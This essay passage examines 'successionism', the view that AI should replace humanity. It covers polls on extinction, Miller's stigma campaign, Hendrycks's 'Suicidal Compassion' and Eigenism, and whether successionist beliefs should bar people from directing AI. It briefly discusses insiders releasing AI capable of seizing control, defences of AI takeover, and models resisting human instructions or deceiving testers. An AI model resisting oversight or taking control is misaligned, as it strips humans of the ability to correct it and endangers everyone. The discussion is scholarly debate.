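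The best evidence on public views of human extinction comes from psychologists and doesn't mention AI successors. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample what they would think if humans went extinct in the next 100 years. Across the samples, 66 to 70 per cent said it would be bad, 21 to 27 per cent said neither good nor bad, and 6.5 to 9.1 per cent said good.

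Critch estimates that 1 to 10 per cent of AI developers feel okay with causing human extinction. In these figures, the comparable share of the public is near the top of that range if "okay" means thinking extinction good, and about a third if it means not thinking it bad. AI developers may therefore be no more accepting of extinction than the general public, who aren't in a position to act on their views.

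The comparison is rough, because only 42 people across the three samples called extinction good. Some may have been thinking of the planet's wildlife, and others may have clicked carelessly. Ticking a box is also much easier than telling a colleague that humanity doesn't deserve to survive. But nobody can say that developers are unusual in this respect without asking both groups the same question.

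Coleman and colleagues also found that people's priorities depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one American sample asked only about extinction, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another sample ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth, just behind law and order and ahead of transport.

### The 2019 experiments

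In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a puzzle of Derek Parfit's to find out what people object to in human extinction. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them from best to worst in that order then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. People who choose the latter regard extinction as uniquely bad, because for them the loss of humanity's whole future outweighs the deaths of most people alive.

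Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants were reminded that survivors could recover and have a long future, and in a fourth, they were told that this future would be free of war, crime and depression. The table gives the percentage in each group who judged extinction uniquely bad.

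| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no prompt | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras die | 44 | 35 | | |
| People become sterile | 47 | 29 | | |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50 | 39 | | |
| Wonderful future if humanity survives | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Without a prompt, most people focus on the killing. They give more weight to the end of the species when nobody dies or when somebody points out what would be lost, although the American result for sterilisation could be due to chance. People who recoil from a developer's acceptance of extinction may therefore be imagining a massacre. Shiller, who rules out force and wants each generation to be smaller than the last, might get a milder reaction. He probably wouldn't get approval, because Coleman and colleagues found that people on average thought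 extinction bad even without suffering.

Schubert and colleagues also asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint. People who argue for replacement on wellbeing grounds need the answer to be a firm yes, because they recommend creating vast numbers of happy minds.

None of the versions included an AI successor. The version with the wonderful future also stated that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Successionists would deny this, because they expect AIs to preserve both. Researchers could add an outcome in which humans die out and a happy civilisation of AIs carries on their work. Without it, they can't distinguish people who want humans to survive from people who want human achievements to survive. The distinction matters because the loss of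 all human progress was among the reasons Coleman's participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad.

### From a "niche position" to "not a fringe view"

In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an essay by David A. Price about people he called the "Cheerful Apocalyptics". Price was used to dividing AI researchers into optimists, who thought they could align AI with human interests, and doomers, who wanted to stop before it killed everyone. He was surprised to meet people who asked what the big deal was. Richard Sutton, for example, compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Price called this "a niche position in the AI world", though one with influential believers. He disliked it, and saw in it both a distaste for the human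 body and a version of "might makes right".

The idea became more sinister as other outlets retold it. Landymore summarised the essay for Futurism under the headline *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, which misdescribes Sutton, the article's main example. Sutton's views were not secret, since he had spoken on the record to a national newspaper. He accepts extinction conditionally, which is disturbing, but he does not hope for it. Landymore is more careful in the article itself, writing only that Larry Page "may be" another proponent.

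In a May 2026 Vox article, Sigal Samuel argued that successionists were "building real political power" and had links to the authoritarian right. Her evidence was that several technology leaders want to escape democratic governments through space colonies or "network states", new territories that companies would build and run on Earth. One of Verdon's investors, Balaji Srinivasan, is a leading supporter of network states.

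This shows that some people belong to both circles, but not that the rich men she mentions accept human replacement. She describes "tech heavyweights who've embraced successionism" and then names Musk, Jeff Bezos, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen as examples of people with such colonies in mind, but she quotes none of them on replacement. Thiel's "Yes" to human survival and Andreessen's manifesto suggest that those two don't accept it. People can object to a wish to avoid taxes and elections regardless of what its holder thinks of AI.

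Musk's bootloader post in October 2026 linked the most famous industrialist in the world to a subject previously associated with an academic computer scientist's opinions and an invitation-only symposium. IBTimes UK used the word "success" in its headline, while critics treated the post as a confession. The critics had a much smaller audience, at least at first. In the copies Torres reproduced, Musk's post had 5.6 million views and Gary Marcus's horrified response had about 31,000. Most people who saw the original may never have learned that anyone found it alarming, so the anger of a few commentators is poor evidence of how the public reacted.

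### The Pope, the populists and the left

Pope Leo XIV had already answered the larger idea in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) published in May 2026. Four paragraphs discuss transhumanism and posthumanism. InfoVaticana's *Magnificent Humanitas* (2026) highlights that Leo treats the wish to surpass humanity as a serious rival to Christianity rather than the fantasy of a few laboratories. In a line that Vox quotes, he responds that people have a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human". National Catholic Register's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’* points out that he describes humanity's task in terms of dignity, justice and fraternity, which are not specifically Christian. A reader who doesn't share his faith can therefore accept much of what he says.

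Samuel finds this kind of answer inadequate. She takes it to mean that technology may cure people but must not enhance them, and she objects that "human" has never been a fixed category, since farming changed the shape of our jaws and algorithms are changing our attention. This is a good objection to anyone who wants to preserve people exactly as they are, but a weaker one to someone who only opposes replacement, because the people whose jaws had changed were still descendants of earlier humans.

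In *Future?* (2026), Denyse O'Leary of Mind Matters, an outlet that covers faith and science, goes further than the Pope in blaming a philosophy. Responding to an essay on Nick Land, a British philosopher who looks forward to a future without humans, she traces the idea to the belief that living things are only elaborate machines and that death ends everything. Some successionists do believe this, but the belief alone doesn't make someone a successionist. Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity without appealing to God or the soul.

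Populist conservatives care more about betrayal. At the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller told politicians, officials and activists that superintelligence would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025) gives the full text. He compared AIs to immigrants who would take people's jobs and never assimilate, and accused developers of worshipping a "sand-god", a name that refers to silicon coming from sand. Very little of the talk concerns anyone's wish to be replaced. Miller mostly discussed what would happen if humans survived, because he had found that many people were "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction.

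The American right is divided on this. According to The Verge's report, partly reproduced in *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, Miller berated another speaker at the conference, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir. Sankar had just praised technology founders as heroes. Republican voters don't look especially hostile to AI. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, 37 per cent of Republicans were worried that some technology would end the human race, compared with 46 per cent of Democrats. In the Bryson Gillette poll, the minority who were happy for companies to press on with superhuman AI leaned Republican.

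Critics on the left mostly ask who gave these people the right to decide. Torres begins an article with an old remark by Sam Altman, who said that if he weren't involved in AI, he would want to know why the people building it "get to decide what happens to me". One Slashdot reader suspected that the talk of cosmic evolution was a cover, and that billionaires only wanted to replace the part of humanity that has to work for them. The objection about who decides would still apply if every developer loved the human race, because a chief executive who wants people to live for ever in comfort under a wise machine is also making the choice for them.

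The two political camps can still agree on a particular case. Marcus called Musk's post terrifying while sharing a post by Miller, and he credited Torres with warning of this for years. But Torres says the right response to people who want an AI utopia is "debate and persuasion", while Miller wants to go much further.

### Miller's case for stigma

Miller asked his audience to help "stigmatize and ostracize anyone trying to build" superintelligence, and to regard developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". Ordinary people can refuse to admire the job, even though they can't take away a developer's salary. Miller thinks laws and treaties alone will not stop reckless development, and that safety research often makes companies look responsible while they carry on.

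Miller had described how such a backlash might work in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), without saying then whether it would be a good thing. If the public came to see AI research as evil, he argued, researchers with other well-paid options would leave for computer games or cybersecurity. Investors would sell their shares to avoid being associated with it, and suppliers of chips, offices and legal advice would then withdraw too. Governments would find it easier to pass laws against it, as they did against chemical weapons after people saw what mustard gas did in the First World War. Miller rejected violence because he thought the movement would lose its moral advantage.

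Miller's proposal applies to anyone building superintelligence, whether they welcome human extinction or fear it, so the public doesn't have to guess what developers privately think. But it also treats an engineer who hopes to make the system safe as the same kind of traitor as Faggella's most enthusiastic guest. Kaj Sotala, who had expected to applaud the talk, complained that it demonised much of the AI safety community, including people who had done the most to understand the danger. Miller replied that many in that community were naive and that the industry was using them.

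The clearest case for restraint comes from Miller's own predictions. In 2023 he imagined parents disowning their adult children who worked on AI, landlords refusing to let to them, and schools turning away researchers' children. He suggested that police might find AI researchers "too disgusting to protect". A campaign to ostracise developers would be trying to bring at least some of this about. Children would suffer because of their parents' jobs, and a movement that opposed violence would have helped to make people feel no obligation to protect researchers from it. Miller may want none of this, but he cannot control what angry strangers do with a list of names.

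Stigma would also mean that the public learned less about developers' beliefs while growing angrier about them. Most guests at the New York symposium already insisted on anonymity. If people could lose friends by admitting that they work at an AI company, fewer employees would discuss their doubts with outsiders, and those who wanted to leave might expect to be shamed even after they left.

The anger may also focus on the wrong dangers. Miller expected unemployment, sex robots and violent misuse to set off the backlash. A reader who replied to *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* thought most of the danger lay elsewhere, and so doubted that outrage over these things would lead to the global action needed to slow AI down.

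Miller's essay contains another reason for doubt. He observed that scientists in fields the public already dislikes, such as research on race and intelligence, tend to be unusually stubborn and thick-skinned because more sensitive colleagues have left. AI companies would probably change in the same way. The researchers most troubled by being called traitors would leave first, and those who stayed would include people who already did not care what the rest of humanity thought of them.

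## The argument that such views should count against a developer

Miller's campaign would condemn everyone who builds superintelligence, whatever they hope for. A narrower argument applies only to people who do not value human survival. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Directing advanced AI is power over everyone.
2. People who hold such power owe it to everyone to protect their survival.
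3. Outsiders cannot check some of the decisions involved, and those decisions depend on what the person making them wants.
4. So a person who does not value human survival is unfit to direct advanced AI.

### Whether anyone has this power

Some critics reject the first premise because they don't believe in the danger. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. In response to such suspicions, Alexander says the company leaders who now warn of the danger gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that these concerns go back decades, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Both replies address where the fear came from, not whether it is justified.

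The computer scientist Cal Newport is as sceptical as Ball, but in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* he objects to the "eccentric way this small group of companies" pursues AI, which is a complaint about who directs AI and how. A sceptic can therefore accept the weaker premise that these companies have the power to seriously harm a great many people.

A harder objection to answer is that no single developer has this power, because rivals would carry on without them. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing human extinction. The total risk is about 9.6 per cent. If one company closed, it would fall to about 7.8 per cent. Most of the danger would remain, but the people running that company would have been responsible for nearly two percentage points of it, or about 150 million expected deaths.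 So they hold power over everyone, even though they share it. If rivals sped up to fill the gap, closing the company would reduce the risk by less, or possibly not at all.

### What powerful people owe

Company directors can object to the second premise by saying that they owe duties to owners and customers, and that nobody appointed them to protect humanity. Total utilitarians can object that the duty is to every being that can feel, so human survival is only one interest among many.

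Hendrycks answers the utilitarians with the idea of a fiduciary, someone who holds power on behalf of particular people and must use it for their benefit. In *Eigenism*, his 2026 paper on ethics, he asks whether the Mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a digital utility monster. If the machine's bliss exceeded the residents' loss, a utilitarian mayor would have to sell. Hendrycks thinks most of us would see this as a betrayal, because the mayor's duty is to the people of Chicago rather than to the universe as a whole.

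The example depends on the mayor holding public office, and the head of an AI company holds none. But taking power without being appointed hardly reduces what a person owes others. A passenger who grabs the wheel of a bus owes the other passengers at least as much care as the driver did.

How much developers must care about humanity is an open question. Everyone has a duty not to kill strangers, but that duty doesn't require being fond of them. A chemical company doesn't need to care about the town downstream as long as it keeps poison out of the river. If developers owe humanity only this, they can meet their duty without valuing human survival at all. Counting their views against them requires a stronger duty, closer to loyalty. The best argument for such a duty is that the town can't always see what goes into the river, and when it can't, it has good reason to want the factory run by someone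 who cares about the town.

### Decisions that nobody else can check

Suppose a trustee manages money for a child and privately thinks the child should get nothing. If the trust orders a fixed payment each month and an accountant checks it, his opinion makes little difference. But if he can decide whether the child needs a tutor or an operation, he could refuse every borderline request and give a respectable reason each time.

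Outsiders can find out whether an AI company ran a safety test, but it is much harder for them to judge whether an ambiguous result justified another three months' delay, when one engineer thinks the model was deceiving its testers and another thinks it made a mistake. If reasonable people could decide either way, somebody who wouldn't much mind if humans died out might be slightly readier to release the model, perhaps without noticing the bias. The same view might also bias whoever writes the guidance on when an AI may resist human instructions.

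The obvious remedy is to add checks, such as a second person's approval or an outside evaluator. Each check makes the outcome depend less on the decider's wishes and so weakens the third premise. But somebody still has to decide what the evaluators look for and how much doubt to tolerate, so some discretion will remain.

Another objection is that money, rivalry and overconfidence influence borderline decisions more often than anyone's philosophy does. This is probably true. But these pressures also affect people who accept human replacement, and those people have one less reason to resist them.

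### From indifference to unfitness

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too sweeping, because indifference to an outcome is tolerable when another motive leads someone to pursue it. A surgeon who doesn't care whether her patients live may still try hard to save them because she is vain about her success rate, and they may do better than the patients of a devoted colleague whose hands shake.

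A surgeon who believes that his patient's organs would do more good in five other people is more worrying, because he has a positive reason to let the patient die. His reasoning is also closer to the wellbeing argument for replacement. Even if he promises never to act on this belief and would keep his word, the patient would still be sensible to ask for a different surgeon.

Developers who accept human replacement differ in what they want and in how they think it should happen. Verdon declares no allegiance to biology, which is a form of indifference. Moravec preferred that humans step aside. Shiller wants replacement but forbids force, and Sutton says change should be voluntary. Someone who puts consent before replacement may be safer than their opinion of the distant future suggests. The premises support counting the view against a candidate, but how much it counts should depend on the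 form of the view and the freedom the job allows, and the premises don't show that everyone who holds it is unfit.

Valuing human survival is also not enough to make someone fit to direct AI. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) is more afraid that some people will use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others than that it will kill everyone. A would-be dictator could value human survival highly because he would need people to rule.

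### A prediction and a claim about authority

The argument draws on two complaints that need different evidence. The first is a prediction that a developer who accepts human replacement may act badly. The second is that people are entitled to be governed by someone who wants them to survive, whether or not any harm follows.

*Near-Utilitarian Alternatives*, part of an online guide to utilitarianism, argues that utilitarians can find someone who is callous towards nature disturbing without agreeing that ecosystems matter in themselves, because such a person may risk serious harm in more ordinary circumstances. By similar reasoning, a utilitarian could distrust a developer who is indifferent to human extinction, even if the developer's philosophical argument is sound.

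The prediction requires evidence that the view leads to harmful conduct, and nobody has yet published a comparison of AI developers who hold the view with those who don't. The prediction also becomes a weaker reason to object as safeguards improve. If a company could make it impossible for a successionist to cause harm, the prediction would be no reason to object to employing one.

The complaint about authority would still hold even if safeguards were perfect. A colonial governor might believe that the people he rules should give way to more gifted settlers. If the law stopped him from acting on this belief and he governed well for thirty years, his subjects would still have grounds to object to being ruled by a man who thinks the world would be better without them.

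However, the public did not elect or authorise the other developers either, even those who love humanity. If the complaint is about consent, it seems to apply to everyone who directs advanced AI. Defenders of the complaint can reply that people who cannot choose their rulers may still say whom they would refuse, and that a ruler who wants them to survive is about the least they could ask for. This is plausible, but no pollster seems to have asked the public whether it would refuse successionists. If a well-informed public did choose a successionist to run an AI company, that would answer the complaint about authority but not the prediction about how successionists would act.

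The prediction of harm applies to anyone with enough access to do damage, including an engineer who could copy a model, while the complaint about authority applies only to people who make decisions on others' behalf, such as executives, directors, officials and those who choose a model's values.

### Hendrycks on utilitarians at AI companies

Hendrycks makes both complaints in his September 2026 essay *Suicidal Compassion*. He begins with impartiality, the total utilitarian principle that a unit of wellbeing counts the same whoever has it. Under this principle, utilitarians have no basic reason to prefer their own species, or even their own children, though he grants that they can have practical reasons to look after them. He cites the philosopher Peter Singer's admiration for Paul Farmer, a doctor who considered it a "failure of empathy" to love his own daughter more than other children.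 The same principle favours AIs over humans if the AIs feel more pleasure.

Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, which leaves humans 0.01 per cent of resources, does not reassure him. He says humans would live in a "terrarium", and that utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose AIs.

Hendrycks regards accelerationists as successionists too, but thinks utilitarians are the greater threat. He argues that utilitarians can promote their view openly and win more people over because it sounds kind, while the accelerationist goal of maximising intelligence, complexity and energy use sounds callous. He also thinks utilitarian reasoning is more common among AI leaders. He cites Critch's estimates that twice as many AI professionals accept human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior as accept it because they think AI would be fitter to survive.

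Those estimates are weak support. They cover AI professionals in general rather than leaders, and the belief that AI is morally superior isn't distinctively utilitarian, because utilitarians care about how much wellbeing there is, not who behaves better. People can also question a view more easily when its supporters state it openly.

Utilitarians may also have a stronger reason than accelerationists to be careful. One reader replying to *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum post that recommended the essay to effective altruists, argued that successionists who want AIs to flourish still need to solve alignment, because a misaligned system would pursue arbitrary goals instead of anyone's wellbeing. Another answered that a misaligned system told to maximise its own wellbeing might do so very well and also wipe out humans. A total utilitarian might consider that outcome a success, even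 though most people would consider it a catastrophe.

In Hendrycks's most concrete scenario, the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians might see this as "lock-in", a permanent choice that rules out much greater wellbeing. If they trusted the AIs' values, they might release systems capable of taking control, even at some risk of human extinction. Hendrycks therefore calls utilitarianism's influence in the industry a "severe insider threat", using the security term for danger from people who already have access.

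Hendrycks cites two people with links to Forethought, a think tank that studies AI governance, as evidence that utilitarians might hand over control to AI. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they would be more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson wrote that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover". Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by a single human, not with democracy. These examples show that some people defend a handover in print, which is very different from releasing an AI in defiance of a vote.

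Hendrycks thinks that once AI systems can do most AI research, it may make sense for the US government to "block the influence of utilitarian insider threats", because companies will then depend less on talented individuals. He doesn't say how the government should do this. Officials could remove utilitarians from their jobs, which would be a belief test and would raise legal problems. Or they could limit the values that companies train into their systems, regardless of who works there. The second policy fits his reasoning better, because once machines do most of the research, their values will matter more than those of the remaining staff.

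Two months later, Connor Williams (2026) returned to the subject in the same magazine with *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. He thinks the effective altruism movement has become too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and he wants humanists to take the lead instead.

### Replies to the essay

Much of Hendrycks's evidence about particular people consists of personal ties. He notes that Dario Amodei shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two central effective altruist organisations and now works at Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's personality, was once married to William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism.

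These ties may help explain who hired whom, but they don't establish what anyone believes about human extinction. People often disagree with their spouses about philosophy. Daniela Amodei told Wired that she doesn't identify with the term "effective altruism", and Askell said it was not a theme of the organisation. A critic may find these answers evasive, but they are the women's own words. Hendrycks's method would also count against him, since he became an adviser to xAI, whose founder has called humanity a bootloader. That connection doesn't show that Hendrycks wants machines to replace people.

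A second reply is that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute a theory. One reader of the forum post complained that Hendrycks treats impartiality as false because he dislikes its conclusion, and pointed out that impartiality would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, which they would have disliked. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats public disgust as proof, but it doesn't answer the complaint about authority. Even if total utilitarians are right, they still need to justify deciding for everybody else.

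The same reader thought the essay gave a false impression of effective altruists, who seem "almost obsessively" concerned about human extinction. A utilitarian may want humans to survive and stay in control because AIs might feel nothing, or might suffer. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. But he argues that nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee both human survival and the greatest possible wellbeing, and he expects that some utilitarians would risk human survival to get that wellbeing.

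That answer makes his case more plausible but also changes it. He now objects to people who would accept some risk of human extinction for a great benefit, rather than to people who would welcome extinction. This group includes many developers who have never wanted a successor to humanity and hope that AI will cure diseases or make everyone rich.

### The costs of favouring those close to us

Hendrycks offers Eigenism as an alternative to utilitarianism. An eigenist judges an outcome by multiplying each being's wellbeing by its connectedness to the judge, then adding up the results:

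S = Σ (c × w)

Here w is wellbeing and c is connectedness. Connectedness is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much of the judge's identity the other being carries, such as memories, values and shared history. An egoist assigns a c of 1 to themselves and 0 to everyone else, while a utilitarian assigns everyone the same c.

Hendrycks tries to stop vast numbers of AIs from outweighing humanity by dividing the credit for each piece of identity among all the beings that carry it. To take invented numbers, suppose a community has a billion people, each with a wellbeing of 100, and 10 per cent of its identity is general material, such as language, that any AI would also carry. The community scores 100. If 100 trillion AIs with a wellbeing of 1 each replaced it, they would share that 10 per cent and score only 0.1, and adding more such AIs would not raise the score.

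But the formula limits only the effect of the number of AIs. If each AI had a wellbeing of 2,000, the AIs together would score 200, and replacing the community would count as an improvement. Hendrycks avoids this result in the Chicago example by saying that the utility monster has no connection to the city. That would be hard to believe of a machine trained on its residents' writing. His theory makes replacement less attractive than utilitarianism does but doesn't rule it out.

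Eigenism also has drawbacks. The blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that it makes a person matter 360 billion times as much to themselves as a foreign stranger does. The estimates in *Eigenism* imply an even larger figure, about 900 billion. They put a person's connectedness to themselves at 0.577 and to all the strangers on Earth combined at about 0.007, so one unit of wellbeing for that person would outweigh one unit for each of eight billion strangers by about 80 to 1. A forum reader noticed that the family dog gets roughly three-quarters as much weight as all foreign strangers combined.

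Hendrycks calls the estimates illustrative and says there are much stronger reasons not to harm strangers than to help them. He also wants public officials to judge from their community's standpoint instead of their own. But a company's chief executive is not a public official, and AI affects people outside any one community. The estimates give a stranger from one's own culture about twelve times the weight of a stranger from a foreign one. An American official who used these weights might accept risks to foreigners that he would not accept for Americans.

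The blogger adds that, under Eigenism, killing people is harmless if exact copies of them survive elsewhere, which would matter a great deal if minds were easy to copy. Hendrycks says shared race provides only "negligible" reasons for concern, and the blogger replies that it should provide none. These objections don't make total utilitarianism more defensible, and the case against successionist developers doesn't depend on Eigenism. Bernard Williams, for example, defended loyalty to human beings without weighing each person by their resemblance to himself.

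### Coxon, Hubinger and the risk that developers accept

Some critics of AI companies think a developer's beliefs about replacement matter less than the risk the developer is willing to take with other people's lives. Two Anthropic researchers gave them an example in September 2026.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the dangers carry on because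 they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, reports that he called this a hubristic gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's internal Slack chat.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct and that people at the company sincerely think AI might wipe out humanity. He put the chance at more than 10 per cent over the next ten years. He believed the company was "trying its best", but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Franzen reports that Amodei called in his essay for companies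 and countries to cooperate to "pace" the frontier and involve more outside observers.

None of these men said that he would accept human replacement. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport nonetheless accuses the companies of disregarding public safety and thinks they are "likely motivated by the anti-humanistic visions of an unsettling ideology". People who love humanity could also disregard public safety, so the second charge needs evidence about motives. Hubinger's alarm about everyone dying is some evidence against it in his case.

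Clara and Tom are imaginary AI developers. Clara would accept human replacement, but she delays releases, pays for outside tests and keeps the chance that her system causes extinction at 1 per cent. Tom wants humans to survive, but he releases his system with an 11 per cent chance of extinction. With 8.3 billion people alive, the expected deaths are 83 million from Clara's system and 913 million from Tom's. Anyone whose only concern is staying alive should prefer Clara.

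This holds only if Clara's 1 per cent refers to human deaths. Suppose that, like the chief executive in the opening example, she counts only one extinction in five as a disaster, because AIs would carry on after the others. Her 1 per cent would then mean a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies. If her own figure rose above 2.2 per cent, she would be more dangerous than Tom. Her beliefs matter much less if somebody else measures the risk and counts human lives.

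Tom's case is also not quite the same as Hubinger's, because Hubinger's estimate covers AI built by anyone, and he may believe that his work lowers it. If the risk would be 12 per cent without Tom's company and is 11 per cent with it, Tom is saving lives by staying. But staff at every leading company can reason this way, and the companies can't all be more careful than average. Krueger told the Canadian committee that chief executives are frightened of what they are a few years from building and want the race defused, but generally don't believe that anything can defuse it.

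The Current Affairs article *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* gives a simpler rule in its title. The rule has obvious appeal for products, but using it to choose people has the same weakness as a belief test, because a developer's estimate of the risk is also a belief. Barring everyone who puts the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 per cent or more would exclude over half the researchers in the survey Alexander cites. It would leave AI to their less worried colleagues, who might build the same systems with less care. Developers would also learn to quote lower numbers, and the public would lose the kind of frankness Hubinger showed.

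If Clara and Tom took the same measured risk, there would still be a reason to prefer Tom. He would have a motive to protect people in situations that no test had covered, and he could at least tell them that he took the risk for their sake, although he would have taken it without asking them. Coxon's complaint that private companies should not make this decision alone applies to both developers, and few people would knowingly let a stranger take even Clara's 1 per cent risk with their children's lives.

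## Freedom of belief and its limits

Accepting human replacement may be a good reason to distrust a developer. Acting on that distrust requires someone to find out what developers believe and decide which beliefs disqualify them from directing AI. Many people who dislike the human-replacement view would also object to giving anyone that job.

### Objections to belief tests

The oldest objection is that people should answer only for what they do. On this view, an engineer who thinks humanity should make way for better minds has nothing to answer for if they have broken no rule and harmed nobody. Criminal law rightly works this way, because a state that could imprison people for their thoughts could imprison anyone. Choosing a chief executive is different because a board has to guess what candidates will do in situations that haven't come up yet, and what they want is part of the evidence.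 A girls' school, for example, wouldn't appoint a head who thought girls should not learn to read, even if the candidate had never acted on that belief.

Belief tests also reward people for hiding their views. This makes the tests unreliable, and it makes them unfair because the people who lose their posts are the ones who told the truth. Defenders of tests can reply that boards could instead read what candidates published before anybody was checking, but this would work only until ambitious people noticed and stopped publishing their views. A better reply is that concealment can be useful. A chief executive who must keep promising in public to protect humanity gives staff, investors and courts something to enforce, even if the promise is insincere.

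Another worry is that whoever runs the test chooses which beliefs fail it. Torres counts Scott Alexander and Dario Amodei among those who favour human extinction, and Hendrycks regards utilitarians in general as a threat. An official who adopted either view would exclude people who have never wished for a successor to humanity. President Truman raised a similar objection in 1950 when he vetoed a bill against Communist organisations, warning that its language was "so broad and vague" that it might penalise loyal citizens. Congress overrode his veto, and the US Supreme Court later quoted his warning. Supporters of a test can reply that somebody has to apply every standard for office, including honesty and competence, and that a narrow definition and a right of appeal would limit abuse. But an appeal panel would find an opinion about the distant future much harder to check than a falsified safety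 test.

Finally, tests could discourage people from discussing hard moral questions, such as whether digital minds could matter morally. The people who build AI systems know things about those systems that philosophers don't. If researchers could lose their jobs for agreeing with part of Shiller's argument, fewer of them would read him, and companies would make decisions about possibly conscious systems with less thought. Defenders of tests can point out that universities would remain free to debate the subject, and that judges also give up some freedom to speak when they take office. This is a fair answer for a few executives but a poor one for thousands of engineers, who would have to be just as careful despite having little of an executive's power.

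### Losing a right and not getting a job

Nobody has a right to run an AI company. Someone a board turns down can still vote, publish, and work elsewhere. Courts dismiss potential jurors who say they could never convict anyone, and few people think those jurors have lost their freedom of conscience.

Being refused a post comes closer to losing a right when every employer in a field refuses the same people, or when the state orders them to, because the refusal then ends a career. American law recognises this as a loss of liberty. In 1959, the Supreme Court said that the Constitution protects people's freedom to follow their chosen profession without unreasonable government interference.

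The reason given for a refusal also matters. When the US government tried to end the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's work on nuclear weapons, he replied that he had no wish to remain an adviser if nobody needed his advice, but he objected to the suggestion that he was "unfit for public service" (Oppenheimer, 1954, *Robert Oppenheimer's Letter Replying to Charges Against Him (March 4, 1954)*). A board that prefers another candidate does not call the rejected one unfit, but a law naming successionists as unfit would accuse all of them, including those who had never sought power.

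### What a liberal society owes people who reject its terms

Anna and Ben are two imaginary successionists. Anna argues in print that better minds should replace humanity, but only if everyone agrees. Ben would release a successor as soon as he could, whether or not anyone agreed.

The political philosopher John Rawls argued that when people with incompatible religions and philosophies live under the same laws, those laws should rest on terms that all reasonable citizens could accept. He called doctrines that reject those terms unreasonable, and wrote that society must contain them "like war and disease". Pennanen points out in *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior* that Rawls never explained what containing them involves. Most readers take him to allow suppression only when there is a clear and imminent danger, because he thought that restricting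 even subversive political speech meant partly suspending democracy.

Rawls would have no reason to contain Anna, who doesn't want to impose anything on anyone. He would probably let Ben publish too, and allow the state to stop him only once the danger was imminent. This standard works for a mob marching on a parliament, because people can see it coming. If Ben directs a company with a finished model, the danger might become imminent only on the day he releases it.

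Jonathan Quong, a philosopher who develops Rawls's ideas, would let the state act earlier. He calls citizens unreasonable if they reject any of the following:

- that society should be a fair system of cooperation for everyone's benefit
- that citizens are free and equal
- that free people will always reasonably disagree about how to live

He also counts people as unreasonable if they accept these ideas but rank something else above them. Anna counts as reasonable as long as she would give up her hopes for a successor rather than override her fellow citizens. Ben does not, because he would exercise enormous power over people without offering them a justification they could accept.

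Quong says that unreasonable citizens keep the ordinary rights and benefits of citizenship, so Ben could still vote, see a doctor and get a fair trial. But those rights don't protect him when he pursues an unreasonable aim. In an interview with Marshall in *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, Quong says that neo-Nazis have no protected right to march in the streets claiming that other citizens lack equal standing, just as they have no right to steal. By the same reasoning, Ben has no right to replace humanity, and he can't complain that refusing him control of a frontier company violates his freedom of belief.

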